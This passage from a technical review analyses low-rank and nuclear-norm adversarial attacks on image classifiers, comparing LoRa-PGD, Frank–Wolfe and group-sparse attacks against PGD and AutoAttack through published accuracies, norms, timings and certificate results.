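For rank 3 out of 32, q is 0.094, which gives a ≈ 1.24 and p ≈ 0.297. The square root of p is 0.545, so an attacker limited to three modes would keep more than half of the gain even if the gradient were pure noise. At rank 16, the attacker would keep about 95%. The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices but is a reasonable guide at this size.

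The table compares this baseline with results for two defended CIFAR-10 networks under random initialisation. The last two rows show how many predictions LoRa-PGD changed, as a percentage of the number PGD changed.

| Rank (of 32) | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: share of squared norm kept | 29.7% | 51.2% | 71.4% | 81.9% | 89.4% |
| Noise: share of first-order gain kept | 54.5% | 71.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
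| Wang2023: changed predictions | 76% | 86% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Rice2020: changed predictions | 82% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

At half rank, both networks are close to the noise baseline, so we don't need low-rank structure to explain why LoRa-PGD nearly matches PGD there.

At rank 3, the attack did clearly better than the baseline. To first order, keeping a fraction of the gain is the same as keeping that fraction of the budget. If the number of changed predictions is proportional to the budget, the attack on Wang2023 kept about 76% of the gain. The top three modes of Wang2023's gradients hold about 58% of the squared norm, compared with 30% for noise.

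This estimate is probably somewhat high. About 5% of the images are misclassified before any attack, and their predictions may change under almost any attack. If all of them changed under both attacks, the ratio for the remaining images would be about 65%, and the top three modes would hold about 42%. That share is still well above the level for noise, and random initialisation probably makes LoRa-PGD weaker than the best possible rank-3 attack. The results therefore support the earlier estimate, based on the nuclear norms of Kazemi and colleagues, that perturbations of adversarially trained networks are moderately concentrated. The same calculation is useless for the ordinary network because both attacks change nearly all of its predictions.

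### Truncating a finished PGD perturbation

An attacker can also run ordinary PGD and truncate the final perturbation to rank r with an SVD. Savostianova and colleagues found that this gave essentially the same robust accuracy as LoRa-PGD in all their tests, so they left it out of their results tables and compared only its running time.

The first-order calculation predicts this agreement. If the gradient's direction barely changes during the attack, the final PGD perturbation is nearly parallel to G. Truncating it to rank r and rescaling it to length τ then gives nearly the best possible rank-r perturbation, so searching within the low-rank set can improve on it only slightly.

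Unless the truncated perturbation is rescaled to the full budget, it keeps a fraction p of the gain instead of √p. For noise at rank 3, that is 30% instead of 54.5%. Savostianova and colleagues mention only the truncation, but they probably rescaled too, because LoRa-PGD always uses its whole budget before clipping. *DUNE* did not rescale, and truncating its finished perturbations to 11 of 256 modes removed about half of their effect.

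### Ten steps against a stronger attack

Ten steps of PGD from one starting point are a modest baseline. In Savostianova and colleagues' formula for PGD, each step is as long as the entire budget, which makes fine adjustment difficult near the edge of the allowed set. A more careful unrestricted attack might widen the gap to LoRa-PGD.

RobustBench instead evaluates its networks with AutoAttack, an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. The benchmark's instructions include an example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In this example, a defended network has 58% robust accuracy against a simple PGD attack and 52% against a shortened version of AutoAttack, a difference of three images.

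For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, Croce and colleagues list AutoAttack results for the networks that Savostianova and colleagues attacked. AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 0% on the ordinary network, 67.7% on Rice2020, and 83.7% and 85.0% on the smaller and larger versions of Wang2023. Ten-step PGD left 1.8% of predictions unchanged on the ordinary network, 69.8% on Rice2020 and 85.0% on Wang2023.

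These PGD figures also count wrong predictions that did not change, so PGD fell short of AutoAttack by at most about two percentage points, apart from differences in the test images. That makes PGD a better baseline than one would expect from ten steps. The rank-3 attack is less suitable for measuring robustness, because it left 75.2% of Rice2020's predictions unchanged, 7.5 points above the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. There is no equivalent check for ImageNet, because the benchmark lists these networks there only for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

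### Time and memory

Savostianova and colleagues timed the attacks on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The table shows the time in milliseconds per batch of 100 images, with the low-rank attacks at 10% of full rank.

| Network | PGD | LoRa-PGD | Truncated PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 275 | 287 | 378 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang2023 | 326 | 335 | 438 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 717 | 728 | 3,167 |
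| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 9,941 | 9,964 | 12,247 |

LoRa-PGD was never faster than PGD. It took 4% longer on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network but only 0.2% longer on the slowest ImageNet network, because the extra matrix products take almost the same time on any network. It was faster than truncated PGD, which spent an additional 2.3 to 2.5 seconds per ImageNet batch on the SVD. Raising the rank to 50% barely changed the SVD time, as one would expect if the code computes every mode and then discards some. An algorithm that computes only the leading modes might close part of the gap.

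Transfer and warm-up initialisation also require an SVD of every image's FGSM perturbation. If the attacker uses the same SVD routine, this should take about as long as truncating a finished PGD perturbation. LoRa-PGD's measured times on ImageNet exceed PGD's by only about 10 to 30 milliseconds, so they cannot include this SVD. The most accurate version of LoRa-PGD would therefore lose most of its speed advantage, unless the attacker can compute the starting points once and reuse them.

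The memory saving applies to storing finished perturbations. Storing U and V takes r(N + M) numbers per channel instead of NM. For a 32×32 channel at rank 3, that is 192 numbers instead of 1,024, or 19%. At rank 16 the saving disappears. The measured sizes match this, with low-rank perturbations taking 2,254 kB at rank 3 and 12,002 kB at rank 16, compared with 12,002 kB for full perturbations. Savostianova and colleagues mention 5,000 images, but these sizes correspond to 1,000 images stored as 32-bit numbers. This doesn't affect the ratios. A more compact encoding with r(N + M − r) numbers would still save a quarter at rank 16.

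Savostianova and colleagues point out that PGD's storage grows with the square of the image's side length, while LoRa-PGD's grows linearly if the rank r is fixed. But their experiments increase r with image size. At 10% of full rank, the factors need about a fifth of the storage of a full perturbation at any resolution.

Low-rank PGD uses only slightly less memory than standard PGD while it runs, because each step still builds the complete image X̃ and sends it through the network. Backpropagation then produces a gradient of the same size, which is reduced only afterward, when it is multiplied by U and V.

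### Is storing perturbations a bottleneck in adversarial training?

Liu and colleagues estimate that PGD requires storing 3Bmnc extra numbers during adversarial training, where B is the batch size and m×n×c is the size of an image. Using two thin matrices per channel reduces this to 3B(m + n)rc, where r is the rank. The factor of 3 matches their earlier count for Adam, an optimiser that stores two running averages for every value it adjusts. Standard PGD stores no such averages, so their formula probably overstates the memory it adds.

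The perturbations take up little memory, even when Adam's averages triple the amount. A batch of 128 ImageNet perturbations takes about 0.07 GiB in 32-bit numbers, or 0.22 GiB with Adam's averages. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, a 2026 paper that reduces the memory for the network instead, calculates that the weights, gradients and Adam averages take 1.27 GiB for ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million parameters, and 9.42 GiB for ViT-H, which has 632 million.

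Training also has to store the network's activations, the intermediate values that backpropagation needs. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) notes that this applies to every method that optimises an attack. In the sparse fine-tuning paper's setup, ViT-B represents a 32×32 image as 65 tokens, and each of its 12 layers represents a token by 768 numbers. Storing just one such vector per token and layer takes about 599,000 numbers per image, 195 times as many as the perturbation, so compressing δ would hardly affect total memory use.

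Time is the more serious problem, since PGD with N steps slows training by a factor of about N. To reduce this, researchers developed "free" adversarial training, which reuses each batch for N weight updates and carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next. According to *Fast is better than free* (2020), free training still took more than 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours, respectively, for standard training. LoRa-PGD needs as many passes through the network as PGD, so it does not reduce training time.

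Storage matters more for methods that keep a perturbation for every training image. One version of the fast training method in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) saves all the perturbations from one epoch (a pass through the training set) and uses them as FGSM starting points in the next. *MemLoss* (2025) reuses adversarial examples from several earlier epochs, which can multiply the storage. One set of perturbations takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and would take about 770 GB for ImageNet's 1.28 million. Storing the ImageNet perturbations at 10% of full rank would reduce this to about 150 GB.

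Simpler compression saves nearly as much space as low rank. Storing each pixel change as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one takes 25% of the space, compared with 19% for rank 3, and does not limit the attack to a few modes. FGSM from an unperturbed image changes every value by +ε or −ε before clipping, so storing its perturbation takes only one bit per value, or 3% of the space. An attacker could also combine 8-bit storage with low rank.

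### Training on low-rank attacks

Savostianova and colleagues recommend LoRa-PGD for adversarial training but, like Liu and colleagues, leave the experiment to future work. The abstract of Savostianova's 2025 thesis, *Low-rank structures for robustness in Deep Learning*, reports that adversarial training with the low-rank attack can improve robustness, but it gives no figures.

The first-order calculation points to a possible weakness of training on rank-r attacks. Training on full-rank ℓ2 attacks approximately adds τ‖G‖₂ to the loss, so it favours networks with small gradients. Training on rank-r attacks adds only τ√(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), and the network can lower this term without shrinking its gradient, by spreading the gradient's norm over more modes.

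In the extreme case, a 32×32 gradient has 32 equal singular values, and a rank-3 attack achieves only 31% of the gain of a full-rank attack. To first order, resistance to rank-3 attacks with a budget of 0.5 therefore guarantees resistance to unrestricted attacks only up to a budget of about 0.15. At rank 16, the guarantee extends to about 0.35. The singular values of real gradients may never become this uniform, but a fair test of low-rank adversarial training would have to attack the trained network without a rank limit, preferably with AutoAttack.

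## What changes when the attack's budget is the nuclear norm?

A nuclear-norm budget pushes an attack towards low rank, because the best small step within such a budget has rank one. Nuclear-norm attacks beat ℓ∞ PGD on several adversarially trained networks at a similar or smaller ℓ2 norm, but on CIFAR-10, attacks with an ℓ2 budget did better still. Comparing attacks at equal nuclear norm also favours low-rank attacks, because it allows their perturbations a larger ℓ2 norm than those of PGD.

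### The shape of the nuclear-norm ball

With a nuclear-norm budget ρ, the attacker may use any channel δ whose singular values sum to at most ρ. This set, the nuclear-norm ball, contains matrices of every rank. For example, ρ/N times the N×N identity matrix has full rank and uses the whole budget.

The preference for low rank comes from the ball's corners. If the singular values of δ sum to ρ, then

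δ = (σ₁/ρ)·ρu₁v₁ᵀ + (σ₂/ρ)·ρu₂v₂ᵀ + …

The weights σᵢ/ρ are positive and add up to 1, so δ is a weighted average of rank-one matrices of the form ρuvᵀ. These matrices are the ball's extreme points, the only points that are not averages of other points in the ball. A linear function on the ball reaches its maximum at an extreme point.

To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by ⟨G, δ⟩, where G is the gradient. By the trace inequality used above for rank-limited attacks, this increase is at most σ₁(G) times the nuclear norm of δ, which is the sum of its singular values. The budget caps that norm at ρ, so the increase is at most ρσ₁(G). The attacker reaches this limit with δ = ρu₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the leading left and right singular vectors of G.

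The table shows how the best perturbation with a budget of 1 depends on the norm, for a 2×2 gradient with 3 and 2 on its diagonal.

| Norm that limits δ | Diagonal of the best δ | Gain | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 |
| ℓ2 (Frobenius) | 0.83, 0.55 | 3.61 | 1.92 |
| Spectral | 1, 1 | 5 | 2 |

The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all Schatten norms, which apply an ordinary vector norm to the list of singular values. In *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) also give the best step for the spectral norm. That step sets every singular value to ρ, the budget's radius, which produces the highest possible effective rank. Their experiments use only the nuclear norm and its variants.

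### The Frank–Wolfe attack

To search the nuclear-norm ball, Kazemi and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method from 1956. Starting from δ = 0, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. Find the leading singular pair u₁, v₁ of each channel of G, and form the corner s = ρu₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Replace δ by (1 − γ)δ + γs, for some γ between 0 and 1.

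The new δ lies on the straight line between two points of the ball, so it is in the ball as well and needs no projection. For the step size, they use

γ = ⟨G, s − δ⟩ / (L‖s − δ‖₂²), cut to the range from 0 to 1.

The numerator is the predicted gain from going all the way to the corner. L bounds how fast the gradient changes, so γ is small when the gradient changes quickly and the prediction soon becomes unreliable. Nobody knows L exactly for a deep network, so the attacker has to tune it.

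The rank bound follows from the third step. Multiplying δ by 1 − γ cannot raise its rank, and adding a rank-one matrix raises it by at most one, so each channel has rank at most t after t rounds from zero. This bound is loose in practice. It allows rank 20 out of 32 after 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and rank 100 out of 224 after 100 rounds on ImageNet, but the published norms imply an effective rank of about 2 on both datasets at a budget of ρ = 3. The effective rank is this low because a few of the rank-one matrices receive most of the weight.

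Finding the corner requires only the leading singular pair of G. Multiplying a vector alternately by G and Gᵀ turns it towards the leading singular vector, and the Lanczos method, which Kazemi and colleagues suggest, does this more efficiently. Two such products on a 224×224 channel take about 100,000 multiplications. A full SVD takes at least 11 million, and this number grows with the cube of the side length. Convergence is slow if the two largest singular values are nearly equal, but either singular pair then gives almost the same gain.

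PGD can search the same ball, but its projection generally requires a much larger part of the SVD. The projection subtracts the same amount from every singular value and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining values sum to ρ. For ρ = 1, the values 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. This removes the weakest mode, so the ball favours low rank under PGD too.

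PGD with projection onto the nuclear-norm ball was a much weaker attack than Frank–Wolfe. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Kazemi and colleagues found that PGD left accuracy at 78.4%, 74.5% and 58.6% for radii 1, 3 and 5, while Frank–Wolfe left it at 44.3%, 3.1% and 0.2%. Both attacks had the same set of allowed perturbations, so the difference must come from how they searched it. PGD's steps may have been poorly sized for this ball, whereas Frank–Wolfe can jump to a corner in its first iteration.

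A random starting point strengthened Frank–Wolfe further, lowering accuracy to 34.6% at radius 1 and 0.5% at radius 3. With a random start, however, the rank bound no longer holds, because the starting noise adds modes until later steps shrink them. More rounds helped little at large radii, since ten rounds already reduced accuracy to 0.7% at radius 5.

The attack clips pixel values only once, at the end. Clipping never raises the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, but it can raise the nuclear norm and push the perturbation outside the nuclear-norm ball. In the earlier example, which adds 0.1 to every pixel of a 4×4 image with a white diagonal, clipping raises the nuclear norm from 0.4 to 0.6. *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) reports an average nuclear norm of about 1.26 for successful perturbations at radius 1 on MNIST, whose images are mostly pure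 black.

### Results on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Small nuclear-norm radii are enough to defeat ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Kazemi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of three such networks from 93–95% to 2.8–3.7% at radius 1, and to zero at radius 3. The attack was less effective on MNIST, where an ordinary LeNet, a small convolutional network, kept 93.8% accuracy at radius 1 and 36.2% at radius 3, while ℓ∞ PGD reduced it to 0.25%.

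The most striking results are on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy (in per cent) and mean ℓ2 norms that Kazemi and colleagues report for 4,000 images and two versions of ResNet-50, with 100 steps for every attack.

| Attack | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: ℓ2 norm | Adversarially trained: accuracy | Adversarially trained: ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.55 | 0 | 50.02 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 1 | 19.67 | 0.69 | 38.30 | 1.45 |
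| Nuclear norm, radius 3 | 1.62 | 1.27 | 16.80 | 3.82 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 5 | 0.17 | 1.68 | 6.62 | 5.80 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 2/255 | 0.20 | 2.53 | 42.07 | 2.97 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 4/255 | 0.00 | 4.55 | 34.52 | 5.90 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, 8/255 | 0.00 | 8.53 | 18.90 | 11.69 |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 6.6% under the radius-5 attack and 34.5% under PGD at 4/255, although the two attacks have almost the same ℓ2 norm. Kazemi and colleagues interpret the smaller norms of their attack as confirmation that it selectively changes the pixels that matter for the prediction.

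A simpler reason for much of the difference is that ℓ∞ PGD does not minimize the ℓ2 norm. Its sign step moves every pixel value towards the edge of the budget, including values that hardly affect the loss. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 6.09, and PGD's average was 5.90. On the ordinary network, PGD at 2/255 had already reduced accuracy to 0.2%, so the larger budgets increased the norm but could hardly reduce accuracy further.

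Kazemi and colleagues also report that PGD changed about 11 times as many pixels on ImageNet as their attack at radius 1. Rounding probably explains part of this. A rank-one 224×224 channel with nuclear norm 1 has a root-mean-square change of 1/224, or 1.1 levels on the 0–255 scale, so many of its changes would vanish when rounded to whole levels. On CIFAR-10, where the same radius allows larger changes per pixel, their attack changed an average of 1,022 of the 1,024 pixels.

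On ordinary ImageNet networks, the perturbations fooled the network they were made for on more than 99% of images but transferred to other networks on only 12% to 18%. On CIFAR-10, at radius 5, Kazemi and colleagues found transfer rates of 84% to 91%. They did not run PGD for comparison in either test, so low rank may have helped transfer, harmed it or made no difference.

### Separating structure from size

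An attack designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small is a better baseline than ℓ∞ PGD. Kazemi and colleagues report results for such an attack on their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which they trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255. The table combines these results with those from the 2020 paper.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 1 | 44.28 | mean 1.38 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 3 | 3.06 | mean 3.37 |
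| ℓ∞ PGD, 8/255 | 49.95 | mean 1.68 |
| ℓ2 PGD, 10 steps | 41.05 | at most 1.0 |
| AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget | 27.36 | at most 1.0 |

At radius 1, the nuclear-norm attack beat ℓ∞ PGD with a smaller ℓ2 norm. But ten steps of ℓ2 PGD, with a norm of at most 1.0, beat both, and AutoAttack did much better still. At radius 3, the nuclear-norm attack had twice the ℓ2 norm of ℓ∞ PGD, so the drop to 3% is weak evidence about the value of low rank.

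The network's training also affects the comparison. This ResNet-18 was trained to resist small changes to many pixels, whereas a low-rank attack can change some pixels a lot. On a second ResNet-18, trained against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the low-rank attack no longer had an advantage over ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 images and the mean norms of the successful perturbations.

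| Attack | Accuracy (%) | ℓ2 norm | Nuclear norm per channel | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, radius 1 | 32.6 | 1.64 | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 65.7 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 33.7 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 0.12 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 24.2 | 1.68 | 4.10 | 0.031 |

Each attack is efficient in the norm that limits it. The nuclear-norm attack looks about twice as strong as AutoAttack when their nuclear norms are matched, as in the first two rows. But ℓ2 AutoAttack matched the nuclear-norm attack's effect with only 61% of that attack's ℓ2 norm, and the ℓ∞ attack left accuracy eight percentage points lower than the nuclear-norm attack did at almost the same ℓ2 norm.

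Restricting the perturbation to low rank still weakens the attack less than it would if the gradients were noise. At radius 1, the perturbation has little more than one mode per channel, and with a norm of 1.64 it was about as effective as an unrestricted perturbation with a norm of 1.0. By the first-order calculation for rank-limited attacks, the leading modes then hold about (1.0/1.64)² = 37% of the gradient's squared norm, compared with about 12% for a 32×32 noise matrix. Using 20-step ℓ2 PGD as the unrestricted attack instead of AutoAttack raises the estimate to about 51%. Both estimates assume that the loss is nearly linear over these distances, which is doubtful for perturbations this large.

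Some published averages make AutoAttack's perturbations look much smaller than they were. Kazemi and colleagues tested a WideResNet trained with adversarial weight perturbation, a method that perturbs the weights as well as the images. They report a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.54 for AutoAttack at 8/255 and 1.49 for their own attack at radius 1. The 0.54 apparently counts images that AutoAttack left unchanged as zeros. AutoAttack turned 31.7% of the predictions from right to wrong, and a perturbation that uses nearly the full ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. Multiplying the two gives 0.54, and the same calculation reproduces the published averages at 4/255 and 16/255.

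With this correction, the two attacks on the WideResNet have similar ℓ2 norms, but the nuclear-norm attack is still stronger, reducing accuracy to 36.5%, compared with 53.9% for the other. At about twice those norms, accuracy was 1.7% under the nuclear-norm attack at radius 3 and 16.3% under AutoAttack at 16/255. Networks trained only against ℓ∞ attacks are thus vulnerable to nuclear-norm attacks, though they are also vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks.

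### Equal nuclear norm, unequal ℓ2 norm

The same problem of size affects a prominent result for LoRa-PGD, the rank-limited version of PGD. Savostianova and colleagues gave each LoRa-PGD perturbation the same nuclear norm as the corresponding PGD perturbation. On Wang2023, the strongly defended CIFAR-10 network, LoRa-PGD at 10% of full rank left 71.8% of predictions unchanged, compared with 85.0% for PGD. When the ℓ2 norms were matched instead, LoRa-PGD left 88.6% unchanged, so the change of norm reversed the ranking.

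To see how much larger the low-rank attack became, suppose each channel of the PGD perturbation has Frobenius norm F and nuclear norm κF. Because a rank-r matrix has a nuclear norm of at most √r times its Frobenius norm, a rank-r channel with nuclear norm κF has a Frobenius norm of at least

κF/√r.

The low-rank perturbation's ℓ2 norm can be as large as κF, if a single mode dominates. With r = 3 and κ = 4 (the earlier estimate for ℓ∞ PGD on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks), it is between 2.3 and 4 times as large as that of PGD's perturbation. Savostianova and colleagues used ℓ2 attacks, for which κ may be slightly lower. The AutoAttack figures for the ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks give κ ≈ 3.6, which lowers the minimum ratio to 2.1.

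The results for Wang2023 suggest that size can explain the whole gain. The third row of the table shows the number of predictions that LoRa-PGD changed at equal nuclear norm, divided by the number it changed at equal ℓ2 norm, with a random start.

| Rank (of 32) | 3 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged at equal ℓ2 norm (%) | 88.6 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| Unchanged at equal nuclear norm (%) | 71.8 | 77.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
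| Growth in changed predictions | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Minimum growth in ℓ2 norm if κ = 4 | 2.3× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× | 1.0× |

The number of changed predictions grew only slightly more than the minimum growth in ℓ2 norm. The actual growth exceeds this minimum unless all r singular values are equal, so the growth in norm seems enough to explain the result. On Rice2020, another defended CIFAR-10 network, the number of changed predictions grew by a factor of 2.0 at rank 3 and 1.2 at rank 16. These factors are somewhat lower, perhaps because the attack had already changed more of the easily changed predictions.

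Savostianova and colleagues attribute the gain to the freedom to make "relatively larger attacks" on the more sensitive parts of the spectrum. This explanation combines two effects, the size of the perturbation and the choice of modes. The results at equal ℓ2 norm isolate the choice of modes, and in those results LoRa-PGD did worse than PGD on every adversarially trained network.

The gain is also evidence against the idea that PGD perturbations have low rank. If they had rank r, κ could not exceed √r. A rank-r attack with the same nuclear norm and a similar spread over its modes would then have the same ℓ2 norm, and the gain would vanish. The size of the gain at rank 3 is consistent with perturbations that spread over many more than three modes.

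The reversal was larger on some ImageNet networks. On Wong2020, PGD left 30.4% of predictions unchanged, while LoRa-PGD at 10% of full rank left 35.5% unchanged when matched to PGD on ℓ2 norm and 14.6% when matched on nuclear norm. Kazemi and colleagues measured successful ℓ∞ PGD perturbations at 8/255 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and found a mean ℓ2 norm of 11.57 and a mean per-channel nuclear norm of 59.07. If the channels have equal norms, this gives κ ≈ 8.8 for ImageNet and an effective rank of about 78 out of 224, roughly half the 161 expected for noise. If κ is similar for the ℓ2 attacks of Savostianova and colleagues, a rank-22 attack with the same nuclear norm as PGD has at least 1.9 times its ℓ2 norm.

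### What ℓ2 certificates guarantee

A robustness certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction for a given image. Most certificates measure size in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that their attack might defeat such guarantees, because no explicit translation between the norms exists. For a single channel, one does exist:

ℓ∞ norm ≤ ℓ2 norm ≤ nuclear norm.

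A perturbation with nuclear norm at most R has ℓ2 norm at most R, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers the whole nuclear-norm ball of radius R. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε likewise covers the nuclear-norm ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ guarantee is of little practical use because ε is often around 8/255 (0.031), while the attacks above use nuclear radii of 1 or more.

An ℓ2 certificate may considerably understate a classifier's resistance to nuclear-norm attacks. For a linear classifier with gradient w and score gap m, the smallest successful perturbation has size m/‖w‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm and m/σ₁(w) in the nuclear norm. If w is a 32×32 noise matrix, the nuclear-norm size is about 2.8 times the ℓ2 size. The two are equal only if w has rank one.

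Kazemi and colleagues tested the relationship on CIFAR-10 networks protected by randomised smoothing. This defence adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If a share p > ½ of the noisy copies falls in one class, the prediction is provably stable up to an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They used σ = 0.5, so a share of 84% gives a radius of about 0.5.

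They then set the attack's nuclear radius equal to the certificate's ℓ2 radius. Each cell shows certified accuracy first and accuracy under attack second, in per cent.

| Network | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.26 / 48.66 | 39.94 / 38.37 | 27.49 / 28.28 |
| WideResNet | 55.90 / 53.89 | 28.97 / 41.65 | 16.83 / 30.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 50.04 / 49.77 | 37.11 / 38.38 | 24.77 / 27.95 |

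Kazemi and colleagues read this as evidence that the attack reaches the certified limit on two of the networks. But in four of the nine cells, accuracy under attack is below the certified accuracy. Sampling error aside, this cannot happen if every perturbation stays within the certified ℓ2 radius.

The likely cause is how they combine colour channels. The translation would still hold if the nuclear norm of an image were the sum over its three channels, but their published norms fit an average instead. An average of R allows a sum of 3R, so a perturbation confined to one channel could have an ℓ2 norm of 3R. If the attack limits each channel separately to R, the ℓ2 norm can be at most √3·R, which is consistent with the norms of 1.31 to 1.65 that they report for CIFAR-10 at radius 1.

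At nuclear radius 0.25, the relevant ℓ2 radius is about 0.43, so the certificates for ℓ2 radius 0.5 cover it. They guarantee accuracies of 39.94%, 28.97% and 37.11%. Accuracy under attack was 8.7 to 24.9 percentage points higher, so the guarantees held. Testing how close the attack comes to the limit would require comparing the certificates with the measured ℓ2 norm of each perturbation.

### Training against nuclear-norm attacks

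Adversarial training with nuclear-norm attacks makes a network more resistant to them, but this resistance does not fully carry over to other attacks. To first order, this training adds ρσ₁(G) to the loss. The network can lower that term by spreading its gradient over more modes, as it can when trained on rank-limited attacks.

Kazemi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a nuclear-norm radius of 1.5 and compared it with the two versions described above. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

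| Test | Trained on nuclear-norm attacks | Trained on ℓ2 attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.59 | 89.97 | 81.25 |
| Nuclear norm, radius 1.5 | 28.22 | 11.54 | 19.14 |
| ℓ2 PGD, 1.0 | 47.87 | 41.01 | 41.05 |
| ℓ2 AutoAttack, 1.0 | 28.91 | 33.37 | 27.36 |
| ℓ∞ AutoAttack, 4/255 | 50.10 | 61.34 | 65.12 |

Under ℓ2 PGD, the network trained on nuclear-norm attacks seems the most robust of the three. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by a further 19 points, compared with 8 and 14 points for the others. PGD apparently misses more adversarial perturbations for this network, and Frank–Wolfe may too, since it follows the same gradients. The network's 28.22% accuracy under the nuclear-norm attack could therefore overstate its robustness.

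On MNIST, training on nuclear-norm attacks was not always the best protection against them. At radius 3, the two LeNets trained this way kept 74.8% and 77.5% accuracy, above the 55.7% of a LeNet trained on ℓ2 PGD but below the 86.0% of one trained on ℓ∞ PGD.

### Confining the changes to chosen regions

A variant of the attack concentrates the changes in a few parts of the image. The attacker divides the pixels into rectangular groups and limits the sum of the groups' nuclear norms. The corners of the resulting norm ball are matrices that have rank one inside a single group and are zero everywhere else. Each Frank–Wolfe round adds a pattern to only one group, so t rounds starting from a zero perturbation change at most t groups.

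The best group for the next step is the one whose gradient block has the largest spectral norm, because that norm is the gain per unit of budget. This agrees with the dual norm that Kazemi and colleagues give in their appendix. The formula in their main text instead selects the block with the largest nuclear norm, which can be a worse choice. For example, if one block has singular values 3 and 0 and another has 2 and 2, the formula selects the second, although a step in the first gains 50% more.

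The attacker can also give each group a weight. A weight of 2 halves the largest pattern a step can place in the group. The best group is the one with the largest ratio of spectral norm to weight. Kazemi and colleagues propose larger weights for smooth areas, where people notice changes more easily.

On the ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks, the group version at radius 3 changed an average of 225 of the 1,024 pixels and reduced accuracy to 34.6%. Kazemi and colleagues measured a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.02 for these perturbations. ℓ2 AutoAttack reduced accuracy to about the same level with a norm of 1.0, so confining the changes to about a fifth of the image roughly doubled the norm.

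Their comparison with two other sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 is unreliable. For both of those attacks, they list average peak pixel changes above 2, which are impossible when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the figures were probably calculated on rescaled images. On MNIST, where the scales appear to match, one of the two attacks beat the group version at the smallest radius. It changed fewer pixels (32 versus 55) and reduced a LeNet's accuracy further (to 90.7% versus 97%).

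Later attacks of this kind have moved away from the nuclear norm. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) describe the nuclear group norm as one recent way to produce perturbations confined to groups of pixels. They report that their own method achieved a 100% success rate and, in targeted attacks, increased group-wise sparsity by 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATOS, another group-wise attack. ATOS slides overlapping windows across the image and penalises a smooth approximation of the number of windows that contain any change. In the paper's own tests on ordinary networks, ATOS and GSE did better than the Frank–Wolfe attack. The table shows the success rate of untargeted attacks and the average number of pixels changed.

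| Network | Frank–Wolfe | GSE | ATOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network | 78.9%, 139 pixels | 98.6%, 29 pixels | 100%, 15 pixels |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 65.5%, 17,663 pixels | 98.4%, 558 pixels | 100%, 666 pixels |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 86.1%, 16,734 pixels | 100%, 374 pixels | 100%, 860 pixels |

The gap was wider when the attack had to produce the class the network ranked least likely. Frank–Wolfe succeeded on 14% to 45% of images, and both newer methods succeeded on more than 98%. This test favors attacks that change few pixels, which GSE and ATOS are directly optimized for. A nuclear-norm budget limits the number of strong modes, but a single mode can cover every pixel in its group.

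## How can a perturbation be written as a low-rank tensor?

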